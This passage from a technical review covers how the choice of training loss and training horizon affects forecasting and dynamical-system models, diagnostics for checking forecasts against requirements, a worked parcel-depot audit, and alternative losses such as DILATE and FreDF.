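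In *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer competitors and again found that all ended in a constant or a cycle. The same group built DynaMix, so independent tests would strengthen the result.

Models of physical fields also become less accurate when they run on their own outputs. In *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), Park, Koric and colleagues tested networks on simulated flows and chemical reactions, including several networks pre-trained on other physical simulations. They compared the average error over steps 10 to 20 with the average over the full run, which lasted up to step 100 on most datasets. The error was larger over the full run in 140 of 144 configurations, and typically about twice as large. Over the short interval, 104 configurations were more accurate than a forecast that predicts the field's average value at every point, but only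 53 were over the full run.

Even a perfect model of a chaotic flow would drift away from the real path after a tiny error at the start, so growing error does not prove that a model is faulty. Park, Koric and colleagues warn that an over-smooth model can look stable because its error is already large at the beginning, which means a small increase in error is not proof of quality.

### Cases in which one-step training works

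Some models trained one step ahead do reproduce long-run behaviour. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to predict single steps of several simple systems within a limited range of settings. When run on their own outputs, they reproduced chaotic behaviour and attractors at settings far outside that range. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a model with a very small one-step error recovered the rate at which paths separate. The paper explains that over a finite run, the error in this rate is at most proportional to the one-step error in the Jacobian, so better training makes the rate more accurate.

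These results are compatible with the failures. A model that learned the one-step rule exactly would also have the right long-run behaviour, but low one-step error is weak evidence that the model's Jacobian is accurate, and noisy data weaken that evidence further. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) trained networks on three chaotic systems with measurement noise of 1%, 5% or 10%. Networks trained with squared error over ten steps learned the long-run distribution well at 1% noise but increasingly badly at higher levels. On the Lorenz system with 10% noise, their predicted rates of change were moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but their Jacobians were completely wrong.

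### Changes to training and their costs

The most direct change is to let the model run on its own outputs during training and add up the errors over $K$ steps:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|x_{t+k}-f^k(x_t)\bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $f^k$ means applying the model $k$ times. In the linear example, the coefficient 1.00 raises the squared error by 0.5% at the first step, 5% at the tenth and 46% at the hundredth, so a longer run makes the mistake much easier to detect.

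Training is harder when the loss is computed over a run of several steps. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves that for chaotic systems the slopes of this loss grow exponentially with the length of the run. The loss also gains more local minima, where training can get stuck. In the paper's experiments, the best run length for training was longer than one step but usually different from the length of the forecast. It also increased with the computing time available, so a designer can't reliably find it with brief training trials.

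Sparse teacher forcing limits these slopes by replacing the model's state with the true one at intervals. The interval is often set to $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time a small error takes to double, which is about 76 steps of 0.01 for the Lorenz system. If the interval is too short, the model learns little about the long run, and if it is too long, training becomes unstable. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained DynaMix this way and found that its long-run results got worse when they switched to standard training. Because the network stayed the same, this is better evidence that training matters than their comparison with other groups' models.

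Matching the Jacobian worked well for Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, but they used the true derivatives, which are rarely available for real data. The Jacobian can also be large, with more than 16,000 entries for 127 variables. Even with accurate derivatives, the method failed on an artificial system in which a small change to the rule that moves the state forward can greatly alter the long-run distribution.

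Ko and colleagues avoid using true derivatives by finding past states that were close together and checking whether the model moves and spreads them as in the data. Their trained models had much more accurate Jacobians than models trained the ordinary way. DySLIM, an existing method that penalises differences between the model's and the data's long-run distributions, matched the distribution slightly better but had less accurate Jacobians. Each method adds two settings to tune. The test systems had at most six variables.

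Jiang and colleagues also match long-run statistics, in two ways. The first compares summary statistics chosen by an expert. The second trains another network to identify features that distinguish one system's behaviour from another's, and performs nearly as well without expert knowledge. Matching only the distribution may still produce the wrong dynamics. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy trained a random model that reproduced the distribution of Lorenz states, but its negative Lyapunov exponent was about −11.8 instead of −14.5. The model also needed about a million samples, compared with 10,000 for Jacobian matching.

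### Why longer training runs can bring smoothing back

Suppose the starting state is known well enough to predict a chaotic series of variance 1 for 20 steps, but not beyond. A perfectly realistic simulation has almost no error for 20 steps. After that, it is unrelated to the real path, so its expected squared error is 2 per step. A model that follows the path for 20 steps and then outputs the long-run average has an expected squared error of only 1 per step after that.

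The two models have the same loss over a training run of 20 steps, but over 100 steps the realistic model's loss averages 1.6 and the flat model's averages 0.8. Training on the longer run therefore favours a model whose simulations go flat. Such a model is no longer chaotic, because its paths all end at the same value wherever they start. GraphCast's training on sequences of up to three days favoured weaker storms for the same reason.

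The problem disappears if the data contain no noise and the model can learn the exact rule, because the correct model then has zero error at every step. With real data, designers can limit the smoothing by keeping training runs within the predictable range or giving later steps less weight. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues judged training lengths by squared error alone, so the best length in their tests could still produce overly smooth simulations.

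### When the mismatch does no harm

Faulty long-run behaviour does not matter to a user who needs only the next few steps and restarts the model from new data each time. In the linear example, if the user updates the forecast at every step, the wrong coefficient adds 0.5% to the squared error however long the model is used, because the errors never accumulate. For a chaotic system, new data must arrive before errors grow beyond the user's tolerance. Updates can be less frequent in systems where nearby paths converge, because the effect of an early error fades.

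Durstewitz and colleagues accept that a user may care only about short-range forecasts, but argue that training for long-run behaviour can improve those too. The evidence is mixed. Hemmer and Durstewitz also trained three other kinds of model separately on each of the 54 systems. Reservoir computers, which are large random networks with a trained output layer, matched the long-run distribution best but had the highest 10-step error, typically 0.86 compared with 0.18 for the most accurate method.

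## Testing a trained model for mismatch

A forecast can fail a requirement because of a bug, a shortage of data or an unpredictable series, and each of these is easy to mistake for mismatch. The designer therefore rules out these causes first, then finds out which target summary the model reports, and then tests the requirements one at a time. It is worth changing the loss to see whether the failure goes away only after these steps. All the tests need data from a later period than the data used to train or choose the model.

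### Ruling out ordinary failure

The first calculation compares the model's squared error with that of three forecasts that need no training: the average of the training data, the last observed value, and the value at the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour last week. If the model's error is larger than that of at least one of these forecasts, the model has excess risk, so the designer should look for a bug or a shortage of data before concluding that the loss is at fault. Andreoletti's transformer failed a comparison of this kind, with an error 1.71 times that of a one-parameter model.

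A model that beats a constant forecast only narrowly has not failed the test, because even the best possible forecast may win by only a little. Ten steps ahead on the autoregressive series with coefficient 0.9, the best possible forecast has a squared error only 12% below that of a constant. False alarms typically occur when a model ties with the constant on an almost unpredictable series, where the constant is close to the best forecast. Comparing forecasts of the mean on absolute error can also cause a false alarm, because an all-zero forecast can beat them if demand is sparse.

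A model can beat all three simple forecasts and still have a lot of excess risk. The designer can't measure that excess on a real series, because the lowest attainable risk is unknown, but can run the whole pipeline, from the scaling of the inputs to the rule for stopping training, on an artificial series with a known minimum. On the autoregressive series, the ten-step forecast should have a squared error of about 0.88 and an amplitude ratio of about 0.35, so an error of 0.97 would suggest a fault.

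Chance can produce a gap of that size too. Neighbouring values of this series are so similar that over 1,000 steps its sample variance has a standard error of about 0.14. It is safer to compare the model's error with that of the known best forecast, $0.35\,x_t$, on the same 1,000 steps. Passing the test shows that the pipeline can learn this kind of series, but a real series may have holidays or sudden changes that the artificial one lacks.

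Researchers can also check the diagnostics on artificial data. Wan and colleagues generated the signal, the noise and the forecaster's error separately, over a hundredfold range of signal-to-noise ratios. On fresh data, the amplitude of the best-scaled forecasts matched the theory to within 0.0015. They trained no network, so this test verifies the formulas and the measuring code but not the training.

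### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard test of a mean forecast goes back to the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz in 1969. It fits a straight line that predicts the outcome $y_t$ from the forecast $f_t$:

$$y_t=a+b\,f_t+e_t .$$

If the model reports the conditional mean, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. A slope above 1 means the forecasts vary too little, and a slope below 1 means they vary too much. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not 0, the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

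A straight line can miss faults that occur only at some levels, such as forecasts that are accurate on ordinary days and too low on busy ones. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, replace the line with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. To draw it, they sort the cases by forecast and start with each outcome as its own group. They then merge any group whose mean is higher than the next group's with that next group, until the means never fall. If the outcomes were 2, 1, 3 and 6, the first two would merge into a group with a mean of 1.5.

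A reliability diagram plots the average outcome that followed each level of forecast against that level. For a perfect mean forecast, the points lie on the diagonal. For a median or quantile forecast, the designer plots the median or the same quantile of the outcomes at each level instead.

The same calculation splits the average loss into three parts:

$$\text{average loss}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

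Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. Miscalibration is the amount by which correcting the forecasts with the curve reduces their loss, and discrimination is the amount by which the corrected forecasts' loss is below uncertainty. The next table shows the results of both tests for four forecasts of the autoregressive series, ten steps ahead. Uncertainty is 1 for all four.

| Forecast | Slope $b$ | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Squared error |
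|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35\,x_t$ (the mean) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| $0.20\,x_t$ | 1.74 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| $x_t$ (the last value) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.30 |
| Random draw | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 1.76 |

Rescaling can repair the second and third forecasts because they contain the same information as the first. The random draw has lost most of its ability to distinguish high outcomes from low ones, so rescaling cannot repair it. A forecast with almost no miscalibration and low discrimination varies little because it uses little information about the outcome. In Gneiting and Resin's example of forecasting a butterfly population, a model that ignored all predictors was as well calibrated as a regression that used them, but the regression had much higher discrimination.

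Gneiting and Resin resample the forecast errors and redraw the curve many times to judge whether it strays from the diagonal by more than chance. They call this method "crude yet viable" because it assumes that the errors are independent of the forecasts. If busy days are also harder to predict, the bands formed by the redrawn curves will be too narrow on those days and can cause a false alarm.

### A false alarm from the wrong summary

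A regression test designed for mean forecasts will reject a perfect median forecast if the data are skewed. In Gneiting's simulated asset market, the median is always 0.455 times the mean, so regressing the asset values on perfect median forecasts gives a slope of about 2.2. A designer could easily misread that slope as a sign that the forecasts vary too little.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, test whether a forecaster reports a mean, median or mode. For a mean, the error $f_t-y_t$ should average zero and be uncorrelated with anything known when the forecast was made. For a median, the sign of the error should meet the same two conditions. For a mode, the test uses a function that counts only outcomes within a certain distance of the forecast, and that distance shrinks as the sample grows.

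They applied the tests to nearly 4,000 answers from a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The tests rejected the answers as means and as medians, but not as modes, so people seem to have given their most likely income. Forecasts of US economic growth by the Federal Reserve's own staff passed as means but failed as medians and modes. For the euro–dollar exchange rate, the latest rate, used as the forecast, passed as all three. When a distribution is nearly symmetric, its mean, median and mode are almost equal and no test can separate them.

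The model the designer wanted must pass a check of its forecast errors against known quantities, but an unwanted model can pass too, depending on which quantities the designer chooses. For example, a constant forecast equal to the long-run mean passes if the designer checks only the average error.

### Coverage of quantiles

The share of outcomes at or below a 90th-percentile forecast, called its coverage, should be close to 90%. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) compares two such forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest over 5,136 hours. Their coverage was 89.7% and 90.9%, both close to target, but the first forecast gave a tighter upper limit, averaging 9.2 m/s compared with 9.7 m/s for the second.

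Windy hours come in runs, so the standard error of these percentages is larger than the roughly 0.4 points it would be if the hours were independent. Treating the hours as independent would make the 90.9% look slightly too high, and this mistake is the usual cause of false alarms. Good overall coverage also does not require skill, since issuing the 90th percentile of past wind speeds every hour would achieve it. The designer should therefore repeat the count for each season and time of day, and separately for high and low forecasts.

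### Comparing models on every consistent loss

Real models miss their target, and then the ranking of two models can depend on which consistent loss the designer picks. For the shop, squared error ranked a forecast of 2 above a forecast of 10, and QLIKE reversed the order. Ehm and colleagues show how to check all such losses at once. For a mean forecast $x$, an outcome $y$ and a threshold $\theta$, they define an elementary score:

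$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose someone can pay $\theta$ for an investment that turns out to be worth $y$, and invests only if the forecast is above $\theta$. The elementary score is the amount lost by making the wrong decision. Apart from minor technical exceptions, every loss that is consistent for the mean is a weighted total of these scores over all thresholds $\theta$. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, while QLIKE gives threshold $\theta$ a weight of $1/\theta^2$.

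A Murphy diagram plots each model's average elementary score against $\theta$. If one curve is never above the other, that model is at least as good under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the user. For thresholds between 2 and 10, the shop's forecast of 2 scores $0.4(10-\theta)$ and its forecast of 10 scores $0.6\,\theta-0.9$. These lines cross at the true mean, 4.9. Below that threshold the forecast of 10 leads to better decisions, and it scores better under QLIKE because QLIKE gives low thresholds the most weight.

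On real data, the difference between two models' average scores for the mean varies linearly with the threshold between neighbouring forecast values, so it is enough to check each threshold that equals a forecast and the value just below it. Ehm and colleagues used this method to compare two sources of US inflation forecasts over 129 quarters. Professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and ordinary consumers at high ones, possibly because consumers had expected the high inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so this pattern could be due to chance. Each band also covers only one threshold, so when many thresholds are checked, a few differences will appear significant by chance.

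### Checking how much the forecasts vary

A well-scaled mean forecast has an amplitude ratio equal to its correlation with the outcomes. If the correlation is 0.35, the ratio should also be 0.35. A ratio of 0.10 is too low even for squared error, and a ratio of 1.00 is too high. The regression slope is the correlation divided by the ratio, so these three ratios give slopes of 1, 3.5 and 0.35.

If the ratio is what a mean forecast should produce but the user needs realistic swings, that is good evidence of mismatch. If the ratio is too low even for a mean forecast, the designer should correct the scale first and test again.

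False results usually come from pooling data. If a model forecasts sales for large and small shops, the ratio and the correlation across all shops will both be close to 1 even if the model only distinguishes large shops from small ones. The designer should measure both within each shop, or across shops at each point in time if the goal is to compare shops. Price forecasts have a similar problem, since repeating the last price gives a correlation near 1 without predicting any change.

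The designer can use spectra to repeat this test at each time scale. This involves splitting the forecasts and the outcomes into slow and fast waves, then comparing the amplitude ratio with the correlation at each scale, as the weather researchers did with maps. The comparison can reveal a model that follows the weekly cycle at full strength but misses most of the movement from hour to hour. Checking only that the forecasts and outcomes have equal power is not enough, because added noise also increases power. The designer can guard against this by splitting the error into information and noise, as Bonavita and Geer do.

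Two sets of values can have the same standard deviation and still differ in shape. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ compares the whole distributions. With $n$ forecasts and $n$ outcomes, the designer sorts each set by size and averages the differences between values of the same rank:

$$W_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|f_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\bigr| ,$$

where $f_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest forecast and $y_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest outcome. For the ten-step mean forecast of the autoregressive series it is about 0.52. Even two samples from the same distribution have a distance above zero. For 100 independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it is typically about 0.18, so a designer should compare the result with the distance between two sets of real outcomes.

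$W_1$ ignores the order of values in time because it sorts them. Green and colleagues showed this by shuffling a simulated series, which hardly changed the distance. Other measures they tried account for order, but they also respond more to ordinary point errors.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the average log loss tests the whole distribution. In *Lossless Compression*, Wan and colleagues measure this loss by how far a model can shrink a data file, but a poor result can come from the file rather than the model. Eight forecasting networks reduced a file of electricity data to between 11% and 19% of its size, but left a file of traffic data at 98% or more. The traffic data had come as a compressed archive, which leaves little to shrink, so the result was not evidence about the networks.

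### Ordering, paths, extremes and past decisions

The remaining requirements need their own calculations.

| Requirement | Calculation | Sign of failure | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Correlation across all series at each time, then the average over times | A value near zero, or well below that of another model with the same inputs | Times at which no series moved |
| Realistic paths | Largest rise, longest dry spell and similar features, in simulated and real paths | Real features outside the range of most simulations | Testing a mean forecast, which ought to be smooth |
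| Extremes | Hits and false alarms over all days, or a threshold-weighted score | Too few hits for the permitted number of false alarms | Scoring only the days with an extreme (the forecaster's dilemma) |
| Cheap decisions | A replay of past decisions, with their real costs | A higher cost than with the current method | One expensive event that decides the result |

In the share data, 684 of the test hours fell on weekends or holidays, when no share price moved. Wan and colleagues left these out and averaged the correlation over the other 1,455. They also warn against pooling all shares and hours into a single correlation, since an investor can only choose between shares at the same moment.

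A replay applies the user's decision rule to each past forecast and adds up what the decisions would have cost. The designer must use only information available at the time, including the first published version of any figure that was later revised. Working out the total cost with perfect foresight and with no forecast helps show how much a better forecast could save. A replay is unreliable if the decisions would have changed the outcomes. For example, a power company might have prevented a peak in demand by warning its customers.

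### Retraining with only the loss changed

The most direct way to test whether a loss causes a failure is to retrain the model with a different loss, keeping the network, data, training schedule and random starting points the same. If performance on the requirement improves by much more than it varies between random starts, the choice of loss matters. If nothing changes, the past data may not contain the information the model needs, or the network may be unable to use it.

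The share experiment described earlier was a test of this kind. Wan and colleagues used three random starts for each network design. For the standard transformer, adding the ordering term to squared error raised the average correlation from −0.011 to 0.120, and the standard deviation between random starts fell from 0.023 to 0.002. They used trading volume as a control, which is useful because a loss that improved everything might just be easier to train on.

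Using only one random start is risky. In another set of runs with the ordering term switched off, one design had an average correlation of 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.061, so a single run could have made it look either useless or excellent. A learning rate that suits only one of the losses can also cause a false alarm, so the designer should try several rates for each. If the model gets extra training on the second loss, the designer needs a control that gets the same extra training on the original loss. Subich and colleagues included such a control when they fine-tuned GraphCast.

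An improvement from the new loss does not prove that the original loss has the wrong minimum. To check, the designer can rescale the new model's forecasts on separate data and measure their squared error. If it is lower than the original model's, the original model still had excess risk, and the new loss only helped training find information that also lowers squared error. This is probably true of the share data, because a well-scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.126 has a squared error about 1.4% below that of one with a correlation of 0.046. If the new model meets the requirement only with a higher squared error, even after rescaling, the two aims conflict.

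### Choosing among models with nearly the same error

A designer who has already trained several models can look for mismatch without training another by using the selection rule from Green and colleagues, mentioned earlier. The designer keeps every model whose squared error on validation data is within a set tolerance of the lowest, then chooses the one whose forecasts have the smallest Wasserstein distance to the outcomes. If the models output probabilities, the designer also rejects any with clearly worse coverage or needlessly wide ranges.

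They tested a 5% tolerance on seven series from each of nine datasets, at every horizon up to 200 steps, for a total of 12,600 cases. They counted a case as a success if the distance fell by a larger percentage than the squared error rose. The first row of the table gives the median across the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Median gain in realism | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 17.3% | 30.6% |
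| Weather | 22.6% | 38.4% |
| Exchange rates | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Road traffic (PEMS08) | 27.7% | 13.2% |

The median gain must cover only the cases in which some model within the tolerance was more realistic than the most accurate one. No model within the tolerance can lose more than 5% in accuracy, so if half of all weather cases had gained 22.6%, at least half would have been successes, which contradicts the success column. For the traffic data, at least half of the cases covered by the median were successes, so those cases can make up no more than about 26% of the total. In the rest, the rule would have kept the most accurate model and lost no accuracy.

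A low success rate thus means that there was often no better model for the rule to select, not that the rule did harm in the other 69% of cases. A wider choice of models should then raise the rate, as it did when Green and colleagues added larger networks. The gain then exceeded 5% in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

These figures are still somewhat optimistic because the study appears to have chosen the more realistic model and measured its gain on the same data. The 200 horizons of one series are also far from independent. Some users would value a 10% smaller Wasserstein distance differently from a 10% smaller squared error. With measures that account for order in time, the median gains were only 7% to 11%, and the success rates were 4% to 19%. The more realistic probability forecasts typically had ranges 26% wider for exchange rates, but their width hardly changed on the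 other datasets.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, a parcel company uses a network trained on squared error to forecast deliveries at a depot three days ahead. Daily deliveries average 1,000 parcels with a standard deviation of 200. The manager books extra drivers for £1,000 whenever the forecast is above 1,300. A day with more than 1,300 parcels and no extra drivers costs £5,000.

The manager complains that the forecasts miss most busy days. The written requirement says the model must catch at least 60% of busy days, with no more than two false alarms for each one caught. The test year had 24 busy days.

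| Test | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Model 14,400; same day last week 22,000; constant 40,000; last value 55,000 | Beats the simple forecasts |
| Artificial series | 2% above the known minimum | The pipeline works |
| Larger network with a longer window | Squared error 14,300 | No sign of much excess risk |
| Regression | Slope 1.03, standard error 0.04; average error 2 parcels | Consistent with a mean |
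| Variability | Amplitude ratio 0.78, correlation 0.80 | Right for a mean |
| Busy days | 10 bookings, 7 of them right; 17 busy days missed | Fails, with 29% caught |
| Replay | £95,000, against £120,000 with no bookings and £24,000 with perfect foresight | Useful, but far from the best possible |

Every row down to the one on variability suggests a well-trained forecast of the mean. The failure appears only when the manager compares that mean with 1,300. Booking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a busy day is above £1,000/£5,000, or 20%, which is the same as the 80th percentile being above 1,300. But the mean usually exceeds 1,300 only when that chance is more than half.

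The company therefore retrains the network with the quantile loss at level 0.8 and changes nothing else. The new forecasts lead to 39 bookings and catch 16 of the 24 busy days (67%), with 1.4 false alarms for each busy day caught. The cost falls to £79,000. Across three random starts, networks trained with the old loss catch 6 to 8 busy days, and those trained with the new loss catch 15 to 17. The squared error rises to about 24,600 because the new forecasts are about 100 parcels above the mean.

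The audit found a mismatch. As far as anyone could tell, the original model was close to the lowest attainable squared error, but it failed the requirement until the loss was changed, with no new information added. A simpler repair could have been to keep the old forecast and book drivers whenever it exceeded 1,200. Because the uncertainty was about the same every day, this would have led to almost the same decisions as changing the loss did.

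One year of data is not enough to confirm that the new forecasts meet the requirement. With 24 busy days, the 67% catch rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The improvement is more certain, because the new forecasts caught nine busy days that the old ones missed and also caught every busy day that the old ones did.

### Sampling error and repeated testing

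To compare two models, the designer can use the Diebold–Mariano test. This means calculating the difference in their losses for each forecast, then dividing the average difference by its standard error, which has to allow for the similarity of neighbouring errors. A result above about 2 or below about −2 suggests a real difference. Ehm and colleagues use this test for the bands in their Murphy diagrams.

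The correction can be large because ten-step forecasts made at successive times share most of the shocks that cause their errors. For the best forecast of the autoregressive series, 1,000 squared errors estimate the average about as precisely as 170 independent ones would. A designer who skipped the correction would get a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

*Facets of Forecast Evaluation* (Jordan, 2016) found that the choice of score, or loss, also had a clear effect on how well such tests detected a difference between forecasters. The sign test, which only counts how often each forecaster did better, has a reputation for missing real differences but was effective under certain conditions.

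Running many tests makes false alarms likely. If a sound model faces seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 30%. With 20 tests it is 64%. The designer can lower the risk by choosing the tests and tolerances in advance and by using a stricter significance level for each test, such as 0.7% for seven tests. Any failure that would lead to an expensive change deserves a second test on a later period. So does a pass if the designer chose the model from many candidates on the same test data.

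### When a diagnostic becomes a target

A diagnostic is informative only if neither training nor model selection optimises it directly. A poor forecaster can pass nearly every test described here. It can get 90% coverage by issuing an absurdly high limit on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. Drawing past values at random gives an amplitude ratio near 1 and a small Wasserstein distance, but a squared error about twice that of a constant forecast. The same problem can arise unintentionally. When Wan and colleagues trained networks on correlation alone, the forecasts ordered the shares better but were far too large.

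Some diagnostics still belong in the loss because they measure what the user wants. The designer should then keep at least one other test of the same requirement out of both training and model selection. In the share experiment, that test was the return on a simple portfolio. The parcel company could use the replay in the same way, as long as it does not also use the replay to choose the quantile level or the booking threshold.

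## Changing the loss to fit the requirement

The parcel company fixed its forecasts by replacing squared error with a quantile loss. This was easy because its decision depends on a single quantile, and quantiles have a consistent loss. There is no standard loss for requirements about the shape of a path or about a decision with many parts, so researchers have proposed new losses for them.

A new loss can change which forecast is optimal, which is what a designer needs when the original loss doesn't match the requirement. It can also leave the conditional mean optimal and only help training get closer to it. The spectral loss that sharpened GraphCast's weather maps changed the optimal forecast. The ordering term in Calibrank probably mainly helped training get closer to the conditional mean.

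### Scoring shape and timing separately

A forecast that shows a sharp drop in demand one hour late can have a squared error at least as high as one that shows a gentle slope and misses the drop altogether. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (Le Guen and Thome, 2019) proposed a loss called DILATE that penalises errors in shape and errors in timing separately.

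The shape term uses dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching or compressing their time axes. It uses a grid in which cell $(h,j)$ contains the squared difference between the forecast for step $h$ and the outcome at step $j$. A path from the first corner to the last, moving one cell across, down or diagonally, pairs every forecast step with at least one outcome step. The shape term is the smallest total along any such path. A forecast drop that comes an hour late adds almost nothing to the term, because the path with the smallest total pairs it with the real drop.

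The timing term measures how far that path strays from the diagonal, where each step is paired with itself. With $k$ steps, it adds up $(h-j)^2/k^2$ over the cells on the path. The full loss is

$$\text{DILATE}=\alpha\times\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{timing},$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Training needs usable slopes, but the cheapest path can switch abruptly when the forecast changes slightly. DILATE therefore replaces the minimum over paths $A$ with a smooth version,

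$$-\gamma\ln\sum_A e^{-\mathrm{cost}(A)/\gamma},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $\gamma$ shrinks. The timing term becomes an average over all paths, with the most weight on the cheapest. The number of paths grows exponentially with $k$, but a step-by-step calculation over the grid takes time proportional only to $k^2$.

The expected-loss procedure shows which forecast scores best under DILATE. In the earlier example, demand is zero except for one spike of 10 units, which is equally likely to come at 18:00 or 19:00. The table omits the smoothing and, where several paths tie for the minimum, uses the one closest to the diagonal.

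| Forecast for 18:00 and 19:00 | Squared error | Shape term | Timing term, in units of $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (the mean) | **50** | 50 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 100 | **0** | 1.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | **0** | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

DILATE favours a full spike at one of the two hours, so it changes the optimal forecast. But the shape term is also zero for a spike that lasts two hours, which doubles the forecast energy. Only the timing term distinguishes these two forecasts, and it is tiny on this scale. An engineer who adds up the hourly forecasts to schedule fuel would still need a forecast of the mean.

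Le Guen and Thome trained the same recurrent network with each of three losses and averaged the results over ten runs. The synthetic series contain sudden steps, and the errors are in the paper's scaled units.

| Data | Training loss | Squared error | Shape error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Squared error | 1.10 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Synthetic | Shape only | 2.31 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
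| Synthetic | DILATE | 1.21 | 23.1 | 14.8 |
| Heartbeats | Squared error | 21.2 | 17.8 | 8.3 |
| Heartbeats | Shape only | 75.1 | 17.1 | 27.2 |
| Heartbeats | DILATE | 30.3 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| Road traffic | Squared error | 0.89 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| Road traffic | Shape only | 2.22 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Road traffic | DILATE | 1.00 | 23.0 | 14.4 |

Training on shape alone gave the worst timing on all three datasets. DILATE gave better shape and timing than squared-error training, but its squared error was 10% higher on the synthetic data and 43% higher on heartbeats. For a simpler network on road traffic, the squared error tripled.

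DILATE optimises smooth versions of the shape and timing errors in the table, so two measures outside the loss give better evidence. One compares how steeply the series rise and fall, and the other compares when they change abruptly. DILATE had better averages than squared-error training in all six comparisons, but some differences were negligible, such as steepness errors of 4.80 for DILATE and 4.84 for squared-error training on heartbeats.

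### Frequency, trend and residual losses

More recent proposals start from the fact that future values are related to each other. *FreDF* (2024) measured this on a standard weather dataset and found that, after allowing for the past, about 37.5% of the correlations between different future steps were above 0.3. When the paper converted each future path into waves of different frequencies, only about 3.6% of the correlations between waves were above 0.1.

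FreDF therefore compares the forecast and the outcome wave by wave. If $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, which gives the size and phase of each wave, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\bigl|\mathcal F(\hat Y)-\mathcal F(Y)\bigr|_1+(1-\alpha)\sum_{h}(Y_h-\hat Y_h)^2 ,$$

where $|\cdot|_1$ adds up the absolute differences.

The conditional mean $\mu$ minimises the expected squared error even when the values being forecast are correlated. *FreDF* calls the ordinary squared error biased because it is not the likelihood of correlated values. If the errors are normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the likelihood leads to the loss $(Y-\hat Y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Y-\hat Y)$. Its expected value is a constant plus $(\mu-\hat Y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\hat Y)$, so the best forecast is still $\mu$. The correlations affect only how an imperfect model balances its errors. A linear model with separate coefficients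 for each step gives identical forecasts under both losses, even on a small sample, because the equations for the best coefficients are the same.

Converting to waves doesn't change squared error either, because by Parseval's theorem a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves the sum of squared differences. Any change in the optimal forecast must therefore come from using absolute differences. *FreDF* uses them because slow waves are usually much larger than fast ones, which makes training on squared differences unstable.

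Suppose a spike of 12 units will occur in one of three hours, each equally likely. The table gives the expected losses over these hours. The last column omits FreDF's squared-error term.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error by hour | Absolute error by wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the mean) | **96** | 16 | **13.9** |
| 12, 0, 0 | 192 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 144 | **12** | 20.8 |

The wave-by-wave loss favours the flat mean, as squared error does. It favours a full spike at one hour only if that hour's probability is above about 46% and the other two hours are equally likely. FreDF can therefore change the optimal forecast when the predictive distribution is lopsided, but it does not reliably produce realistic peaks. The mean stays optimal for a normal distribution.

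*vLinear* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss, TransDF, which compares forecasts and outcomes after a transformation that removes the correlation between time steps. If that transformation is a rotation, it again leaves squared error unchanged, so any gain would have to come from weighting the components or using absolute differences.

*DBLoss* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an exponential moving average to split the future path into a trend and a seasonal part, then scores each separately. The trend of the average path is the average of the possible trends, so if both parts use squared error, the conditional mean is still the best forecast. The designer can give the trend more weight in training, but this will not restore seasonal swings that the past cannot predict.

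Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RI-Loss*, begin from the idea that a good model's errors should look like random noise. Their loss is

$$\text{mean squared error}+\lambda\exp\bigl(-\tau\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y-\hat Y,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence and is zero only when two quantities are independent. The extra term uses it to reward errors that depend on a random series $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues report better forecasts across eight datasets and five models, but it is unclear why. If $\varepsilon$ is drawn separately from the data, it is independent of every model's errors, so in a large sample the extra term has the same value for all models. Any benefit from the term would have to come from its effect on small batches during training.

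### The Procrustean argument against pointwise losses

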